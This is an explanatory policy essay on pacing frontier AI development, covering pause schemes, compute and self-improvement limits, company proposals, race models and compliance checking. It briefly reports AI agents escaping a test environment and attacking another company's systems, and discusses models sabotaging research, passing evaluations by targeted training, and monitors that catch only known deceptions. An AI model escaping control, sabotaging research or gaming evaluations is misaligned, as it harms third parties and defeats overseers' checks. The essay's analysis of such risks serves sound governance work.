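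Developers could not yet apply the scheme consistently, because Alaga and Schuett leave two central questions open: how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and what makes two models similar. They suggest judging similarity by design, size, training data or compute, but a rival could claim that its model was different because it was trained on other data, and keep developing it. The danger threshold is hard to set because pauses are so disruptive that they should be rare, but missing a danger could cause severe harm. A false alarm by one developer would also stop everyone, as a mistaken veto would.

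Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. A single auditor could test every participant's models, and all participants would pause if any model failed. The law could also require both the tests and the pause. An agreement between rivals raises competition law problems, and Holland & Knight warn that existing American protections for joint research only partly cover pacing agreements. An auditor might reduce this risk by telling the companies about a failed test, so that they need not contact each other. Legislation wouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill, but they would have to wait for it to pass.

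Under the scheme, the developer works on understanding and repairing one model during a pause. Afterwards, it can resume whatever it was building.

### Limits on computing power and automated research

A rule can also apply all the time, not just after a model fails a test. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published four options for American companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a given jurisdiction.

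The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep in house. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can restart.

A milder option lets some training continue. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including its next model. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so that auditors wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety research. It would have little reason to use that share for commercial breakthroughs, since its rivals could read the results. The government would measure capabilities regularly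 and adjust the percentages.

Auditors can check the share of computing power a company uses for training more easily than they can check a model's abilities, but under a 5% cap, a company that doubles its stock of chips can also double its training compute. The cap may also slow development less than it appears to, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If each step took ten times as much, cutting a company's training share from 50% to 5% would set it back by one step.

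Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting automated research as an alternative to these shares. Companies could not use a model to develop AI until perhaps nine months after it finished training. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

The most ambitious option is to cap the risk each company may impose, as estimated by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best regime if governments ran it well, because it rewards companies for choosing less efficient but safer designs and lets them advance when they have strong evidence of safety. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. But a company that stayed at that limit for a year would impose a risk of about 11%, and five companies doing so independently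 would together impose about 45%. Hardly anybody would accept that total, even though every company had obeyed the rule. The limit should therefore be set for the whole industry and then divided among the companies.

Lifland and colleagues spent most of a week on these proposals and call them tentative. They regard the pause, the compute shares and the research limit as imperfect proxies for lowering risk. The risk limit targets risk directly but needs more preparation, and an incompetent or malicious government could more easily misuse it because it relies on subjective estimates. Auditors would also have to recognise when a company is using AI to automate its research. This difficulty affects the nine-month rule at least as much, since it is unclear whether an engineer who asks a new model to fix one bug in the training code is breaking the rule.

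The pause and the nine-month rule mostly affect how fast AI is developed. The compute shares also shift work towards safety, and the risk limit gives companies a reason to prefer one design over another.

### Delays before release

American regulation seems to be heading towards a simpler approach, in which companies keep building but hold each finished model back longer for testing. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing because the delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

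A release delay protects the public from misuse of a new model, but not from accidents inside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of the agents were running an internal research model. Delaying that model's release for longer would not have prevented the escape or the attack.

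### What Anthropic does and what it asks of others

During 2026, Dario Amodei's proposals moved from controlling releases towards controlling development. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. It proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block a model's deployment.

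By September he had become convinced that testing was not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons, which were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. By pacing he does not mean that companies should stop training. They should take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. On this definition a company that finished its safeguards early could go ahead early, whereas the AI Futures Project's definition is about dates. Amodei set out three steps:

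1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in their way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

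Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is also the only one that a company can take alone. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing:

| Principle | What Anthropic does | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs, with approval from its own responsible officer | Assessments before training, internal use and release, and disclosure of serious incidents |
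| Testing and auditing | Has agreed to assessment by METR, an independent evaluator | Tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with official power to block training or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | Employee-like access at every frontier company |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend |
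| Pacing the frontier | Has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models | Power to stop training or deployment when safeguards do not match a model's capabilities |

Little of what Anthropic does is binding. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei calls these actions "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise, and that the 14-day wait is a trial. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) explains that the pause on releases is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic can end the pause when it likes.

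Anthropic delayed the training run by its own choice rather than under a rule, and in January it will decide whether it has made enough progress to begin. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Sceptics quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) think the company missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed the postponement in October and described it as a step to protect its models from theft. That fits Amodei's explanation, but an outsider cannot rule out the sceptics' version. If Anthropic had published in advance the security test it had to pass, outsiders could have checked the result and rivals could have applied the same test to themselves.

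A waiting period is much easier to copy, but its length matters a lot. If training took no time, the self-improvement loop could repeat 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, four times with a 90-day wait, and only once or twice with the AI Futures Project's nine months. If each turn of the loop now takes four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by at most 12% and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

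The legal version would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A company could avoid the law by making ten small improvements instead of one large one. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that completed its waiting period.

News reports describe the fifth principle differently. Stanton describes it as moderating how fast capabilities advance across the industry, while Mynavi News describes authorities stopping models whose safeguards fall short of their capabilities. The two descriptions are compatible if every new level of capability requires new safeguards, because the industry can then advance only as fast as it develops those safeguards. Unlike a fixed delay, this requirement gives companies a reason to finish the safety work sooner.

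Some critics doubt that such laws would have much force. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but does not see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company could not game. He charges that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California law and uses another in practice. Others want a ban, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports on a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban needs no condition for resuming development, but its drafters still have to define what triggers it.

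### A speed limit in numbers

Suppose governments wanted to halve the pace of AI progress. They would need a yardstick, and Lifland and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. The best model stood at 167 in September 2026, and the top score has been rising by about 15 points a year. A rule could allow 7.5 points:

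| September | Top score on the present trend | Highest score allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 167 | 167 |
| 2027 | 182 | 174.5 |
| 2028 | 197 | 182 |

Under the rule, a score of 182 would be two years away instead of one. If a model went over the limit, its developer would have to stop training it and leave it unused until the limit rose to the model's score. If a model scored 177 in September 2027, it would be 2.5 points over the limit, and its developer would have to wait four months to use it.

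A drafter also has to decide whether to set one ceiling for the industry or a separate limit for each company. Under a common ceiling, a company scoring 160 could gain 14.5 points in the first year and catch up with the leader. If each company could add only 7.5 points a year to its own best score, that company would stay seven points behind for as long as the rule lasted. The leader would therefore prefer separate limits, and its rivals would prefer a common ceiling.

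### How the limit could fail

The limit relies on estimated scores, which Epoch AI revises. At 7.5 points a year, a one-point revision is equivalent to 49 days. A revision could therefore put a company in breach even if its model hadn't changed. Governments could freeze one version of the index, but models would eventually pass nearly all its tests, and the frozen score would then barely rise however much they improved.

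Epoch AI also can't score models that nobody outside the company can use. Freedom Bunker relays insiders' claims that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than any they have shipped. A company could keep its public models under the limit and do its research with a much stronger one. Lifland and colleagues would let third parties test internal models, which would help. But a developer can't be sure of a model's score before training it, so the rule would also need forecasts, or tests at intervals during training.

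Developers can also manipulate their index scores through training. They usually want high scores, but under this rule they would want low ones. A company could train its model less on the subjects the index covers and more on skills it leaves out, such as running AI experiments. The model might then score 174 and be as useful for research as one that scored 182. Lifland and colleagues recommend some private tests, which would make it harder to target particular questions, but a company could still neglect whole subjects.

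Research would also continue under the limit. If companies' methods kept improving at the old rate, after two years they could build a model that scored 197 while the limit stood at 182. If governments then lifted the limit, or someone stole the methods and ignored the limit, 15 points of progress could arrive almost at once. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection to another proposed limit in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), and he would cap compute instead.

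The proposal he was criticising relies on a common measure that OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to adopt. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) identifies it as perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. On a logarithmic scale, the perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the limit. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea of common limits, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied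 to model intelligence metric* (2026).

Companies split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 104, but the first splits it into 130 tokens and the second into 160. Their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.65, so only the second appears to have gone below 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, and defenders of the proposal replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

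A bigger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart, because OpenAI made nearly all its progress in later stages. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all that progress. Pachocki does say that limits should also use other measurements. But the researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

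### Giving the limit a direction

Even if the scores were perfect, the 7.5-point limit would control only how fast models improve. A model that reached 182 in 2028 could be just as deceptive as the one that would have reached it in 2027. Amodei's case for pacing depends on how companies use the extra time. He thinks another year or two of work on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the aims people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. But a company could spend the extra year on advertising instead of alignment and still keep to the limit.

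No rule required Anthropic to use its own delay for safety, but it says it did. It moved dozens of technical staff to security and alignment, with more than a hundred to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

Pachocki's limit would require something similar. Developers could go past it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would redirect more of developers' work. They would first set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. A company with a year to spare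 would gain by doing safety research or helping hospitals use its existing models, but not by racing to build a stronger one. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and for now they recommend only preparing for it.

A drafter could also use the numerical limit to steer the direction of development. Outside testers would train copies of each company's newest model to deceive, and the company could use its next 7.5 points only if its monitoring caught, say, 95 of every 100 deceptions. To go faster, companies would have to get better at detecting deception. They would also be tempted to build monitors that caught the testers' deceptions and little else, so the testers would have to keep inventing new deceptions.

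## Making compliance worthwhile when rivals may defect

The two companies in the Hi-Lo game cared only about what was best for the world. Real developers also want customers, investors and the credit for being first, so a company may gain by breaking a rule that it would like its rivals to keep. The numbers below show what each result is worth to company A, and B's position mirrors A's:

| | B holds back | B races |
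|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
| A races | 8 | 4 |

If A holds back while B races, A loses business to B and is still exposed to the risks of B's rushed model. Racing alone wins A the business but exposes it to the risks of its own rushed model. If p is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 8p + 4(1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better for A only if p is greater than two-thirds. In the Hi-Lo game, a probability of 37.5% was enough because releasing alone was worth nothing.

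More rivals make this harder. Suppose A has five rivals, and its restraint pays off only if all five hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to hold back, since 0.92 to the fifth power is roughly two-thirds. If A thinks each is 90% likely, the chance that all five hold back is only 59%, and A should race. A regulator that all five obey would help because their choices would no longer be independent. If they were certain to comply or defect together, A would need only 67% confidence in the whole group.

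Trust stops mattering once racing alone is worth more than joint restraint. If the payoff for racing alone in the table rises from 8 to 12, A does better by racing even when it is certain that B will hold back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 4.

A penalty can fix this. If a regulator charges a company 4 points whenever it races, racing brings 8 points against a rival that holds back and 0 against one that races. A then does better by holding back if there is any chance that B will too. With a penalty of 3, that chance would have to exceed 50%, and a penalty of 2 or less would never make holding back the better choice. The penalty must also apply when both companies race. If the regulator fined only a company that raced alone, A would again need B to be at least two-thirds likely to hold back.

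### What makes restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed the same kind of game and named five factors that make cooperation more likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. One factor is trust, the p above. The others each concern one cell of the table:

| Factor | Change in A's payoff | A way to bring it about |
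|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both hold back: 10 becomes 12 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | A holds back alone: 0 becomes 2 | A careful company keeps some customers who value safety |
| Low advantage | A races alone: 8 becomes 6 | Regulators fine companies that cut corners |
| Shared downside | Both race: 4 becomes 2 | Courts make companies pay for the harm they cause |

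With these numbers, any one of the changes lowers the trust that A needs from 67% to 50%. Most real measures change several payoffs at once, as a fine on all racing does. Companies may also misjudge the payoffs. An executive who underestimates how much a mutual race would hurt her own company needs better evidence rather than a new law.

Drug companies also profit from being first to market, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge whether a model is safe and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

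Self-regulation can fill some of the gap, though its record is mixed. Observers generally consider the American nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest one reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. An AI standards body without that backing would be more like Responsible Care.

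Repeated dealings also encourage compliance, because a company that defects can expect retaliation later. But if AI advances so fast that one generation of models determines who leads, there is effectively no later chance to retaliate. Askell and colleagues also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that late entrants to a market often do better. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to race.

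### How competition erodes safety

Companies can choose how careful to be, and a little less care may be enough to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
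- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

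When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But this also raises the risk of disaster by ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning. Teams stop lowering safety when the expected gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), and never start if µ is at least en. With µ = 2, five teams and full enmity (e = 1), s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

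Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for two other cases, in which each team knows its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. With µ still at 2, they produce these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
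| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between rivals. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (a value of 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

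This makes drafting a standard awkward, since companies can already see from public rankings how close their rivals are. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to be more open about their intentions and actions, because this builds trust. The two positions are compatible if companies disclose their safeguards and say less about their capabilities. A speed limit based on test scores makes that separation difficult, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder agreement.

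In the model, the race ends when one team wins, whereas AI companies may go on competing indefinitely to stay ahead. The model's teams also choose only how much care to take, but real teams can make promises to each other as well.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can reduce a rival's temptation to race by committing to match what the rival does. Suppose B gets 12 if it races alone, 10 if both companies hold back, and 4 if both race. If A is bound to do whatever B does, B can no longer race alone. It can get only 10 or 4, so it should hold back.

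This works only if A notices a breach. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year and A takes m months to find out that B is racing. B earns at a yearly rate of 12 until then and 4 afterwards, for a total of 4 + 2m/3, which is less than 10 if A finds out within nine months. But nine months would be far too late if a head start of a few weeks could decide the race.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A careful project in the lead that believed this promise could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would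 overtake it.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides OpenAI published in April, does not contain it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Yet OpenAI still had the Charter, including the promise, on its website in late June. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further, but that forecast gives a rival little to rely on. He also commits to being transparent about when and why the company's principles change, so his silence about this one is odd.

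There is a case for dropping OpenAI's promise to assist the leading project. Altman wants to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and the promise would have added OpenAI's strength to whichever project was ahead. It was also hard to rely on, since OpenAI could always have judged that the leading project was not value-aligned or not close enough to AGI. In the race model, however, merging teams usually lowers the risk.

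Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

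A company that pledges to pause unconditionally gets 0 if its rival races. But the pledge also assures the rival that the company will pause, and if racing alone is worth only 8, that assurance is enough to make the rival hold back. If racing alone is worth 12, the rival will take advantage of the pledge by racing. Dropping the pledge therefore makes sense for a company that thinks its competitors are ruthless, but may be a mistake if they are merely nervous.

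Another drawback of making restraint depend on a significant lead is that two companies level with each other would not pause, even if both would gladly pause together. A clause tying the pause to what close competitors do would cover this case.

Amodei still argues against a general pause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), he calls one "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Amodei also promises that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would know when that point had come, or why anyone should expect him to stop then. He would like Amodei to say, as the writer Scott Alexander has requested, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The answer would be useful to rivals, because assurances that others will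 comply cannot win over a company that would rather race than join a pause everyone observes.

### Penalties and competition law

Companies already face liability for harm they cause, and Amodei wants new laws to preserve that liability even for companies that comply with them. Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the expected loss to a company worth $1 trillion is at most $10 billion. A fine for skipping a safeguard avoids this problem because the regulator can collect it before anything goes wrong.

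Governments can also withhold resources that developers need. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested restricting the electricity and water that data centres use, but she thought a coordinated slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

Companies can't easily punish a rival for defecting, because jointly refusing to deal with it could look like an illegal boycott. Amodei has asked the American government for waivers from competition law. Altman replied that OpenAI needs neither legislation nor an exemption before it addresses safety. His point holds for measures a company can take alone, such as letting in outside evaluators, but a company will accept a limit on development speed only if its rivals accept it too.

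Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the waivers. He says a few powerful laboratories in one country would be writing the rules for everybody behind "an antitrust waiver". Those laboratories could design a limit that suited their own products and kept newcomers out. A government could meet much of this objection by setting the limit itself after hearing from smaller companies and the public. The companies would then not need to agree among themselves.

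### Racing to the top

Amodei hopes that competition can also push companies towards safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic would show by example that a responsible practice is workable, and market pressure would spread it to the rest of the industry. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

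In the game, good recruits raise the payoff for holding back alone. If they are worth 2 points, the trust A needs in its rival falls from 67% to 50%. The recruiting advantage fades as rivals copy the practice, but by then the practice has spread. This incentive probably works best for measures that require little sacrifice, since no number of good recruits would make up for losing a year's lead.

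Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story, though he suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His more serious objection is that Anthropic gets this influence by racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. He believes even the industry's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so the influence is not worth the added racing. He adds that a company could set an example from second place.

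The race model can help estimate how much good the example would have to do. With µ at 2, full enmity and no team knowing any team's capability, two teams run no risk of disaster, but adding a third team raises the risk to 33%. The newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all three by one-third to bring the risk back to zero. Anthropic differs from this extra team because its staff might otherwise be working for a competitor, and the model does not account for teams copying each other's safeguards. Still, a company that joins a race to improve it has to offset the pressure it adds.

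### Can one country slow down alone?

American law could assure each American developer that other American developers will comply, but not that Chinese ones will. How much this matters depends on what a developer gets by holding back alone. In the first game, if an American developer still got 5 for holding back while its Chinese rival raced, it should hold back whatever the rival did, because racing too would get it only 4.

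ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow the American lead. It calls following the lead "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese companies draft by training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), adopting methods that American companies have already tested, and buying training materials months later at a fraction of the price.

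The estimate of the present gap comes from Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of American and Chinese models of similar ability. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies keep their best models in house for longer. The estimate of the gap without drafting comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them 13 months ahead. It then estimated from scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation recovers six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk thinks the true figure is somewhat higher because distillation is only one kind of drafting. It also reports that other estimates vary a good deal, so the 13 to 14 months is a rough guide.

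An American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies progress partly by copying American ones, which is known as drafting. Suppose a law halved the pace of American progress. If Chinese companies carried on as before, a seven-month American lead would be gone after 14 months. If half of the slowdown passed through to them because they had less to copy, the lead would last 28 months. It might never disappear entirely, since a Chinese company that caught up would have no one left to copy.

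ChinaTalk similarly expects that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. A longer wait before release might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also wait longer for new models to learn from. The United States could therefore regulate without an agreement with China.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around its defences. Success would widen the lead, but American restraint would then do less to slow China, so a government that relies on both a wider lead and a slower China would be counting some of the benefit twice. With a lead of 13 and a half months and no drafting, China would catch up in 27 months if American companies halved their pace, about the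 same as before.

Export controls work differently, because they slow Chinese developers whatever American ones do. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a source who expects the time between major releases from the Chinese company Moonshot to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all such access. Analysts think Huawei's chips may make up part of the shortfall in computing power by 2027. Such controls give American companies more room to slow down, but they are not a standard that China shares, and they may well increase the hostility that makes races dangerous.

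A larger lead over rivals may not produce restraint. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". By that reasoning, every month would still count if the lead were twice as long. A law that made pacing conditional on a lead would have to specify how many months are enough and who measures the lead.

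China may also want different things from AI than Americans imagine. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government, and China's armed forces want it too. If he is right, being first to the most powerful model matters less to Beijing than to an American laboratory, so China has less to gain by racing alone, though that wouldn't make it accept American terms. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

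Amodei thinks the easiest agreement with China would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest of all. This order roughly matches how much a government would gain by cheating. A government gives up almost nothing by stopping its companies from helping people make biological weapons, even if the other government breaks its word, but one that pauses while the other continues could lose its whole lead.

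## Checking compliance without a central authority

A penalty deters a developer only if somebody notices the breach. The fine of 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma above worked only because the regulator always collected it. A regulator that catches half of all breaches needs a fine of 8 points to have the same effect, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine of 40. Nobody has the right to inspect every frontier developer, so developers and governments need other ways to monitor one another.

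### What others need to see

To judge a developer, outsiders need to know what it trained, how it tested the result, what the tests found and what it did about the findings. Training is the easiest to notice, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. But a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A company can truthfully say that it tested a model without disclosing that it made ten attempts rather than a thousand. Repairs are even harder to judge, because a patch that makes a model pass one test may leave the underlying fault in place.

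Companies can't publish all this, because rivals would copy their training methods and criminals would learn how a model broke into a network. Someone therefore has to examine the evidence for everyone else and report on it in a way they can trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Other evaluators should make the same kind of statement, so that readers know whether the redactions in a report matter.

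### Lessons from pastures and canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had maintained a shared resource for generations without a private owner or a government running it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she drew eight design principles from cases such as Swiss pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. Three bear directly on compliance: users monitor each other or employ monitors who answer to them, penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences, and disputes go to a cheap local forum.

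Monitoring need not take much effort or money. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer is already waiting and will notice if the one ahead runs over time. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official fined people who put too many cows on the common pasture, and kept half of each fine. Ostrom argued that people in such places comply as long as they can see that most others do. Monitoring therefore catches cheats and also builds the trust that restraint depends on.

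Frontier developers have no equivalent of the waiting farmer. They can study a rival's model once it is on sale, but not the stronger model the rival may be using internally. They have begun to admit outside monitors, so they partly meet this principle.

They do much worse on graduated sanctions, since there are currently few penalties between bad publicity and a lawsuit. Small first penalties make sense when monitors make mistakes. Suppose an auditor checks six compliant developers every quarter and wrongly finds a breach in 5% of checks. Over a year, the chance of at least one false accusation is 71%, and few developers would join a scheme in which that meant expulsion. But a light first penalty is a poor response to a breach that nobody can undo. A standard can address this by separating precaution from punishment. The developer stops the suspect work at once, regardless of who turns out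 to be at fault, and any fine starts small.

Developers also lack a quick way to settle disputes. Farmers around Valencia take theirs to a water court, whose elected members meet on Thursdays and usually decide on the spot. By contrast, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and a case like that can take years. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for resolving disputes between the company and its own assessors, but not disputes with rivals.

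Frontier AI only partly meets Ostrom's other five principles. Its boundaries are fairly clear because the developers are few and know one another, although newcomers can blur those boundaries. Governments partly recognise the developers' right to organise, since the White House convened six companies, but competition law still limits what they can agree. The rules do not yet share burdens in proportion to benefits, and most people affected by the results have no part in changing the rules. Local, national and international rules exist, as Ostrom recommended for large systems, but nobody designed them to fit together.

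### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The Indian Express reports that under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would use their employee-like access to check that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell whether the company skipped a precaution during training.

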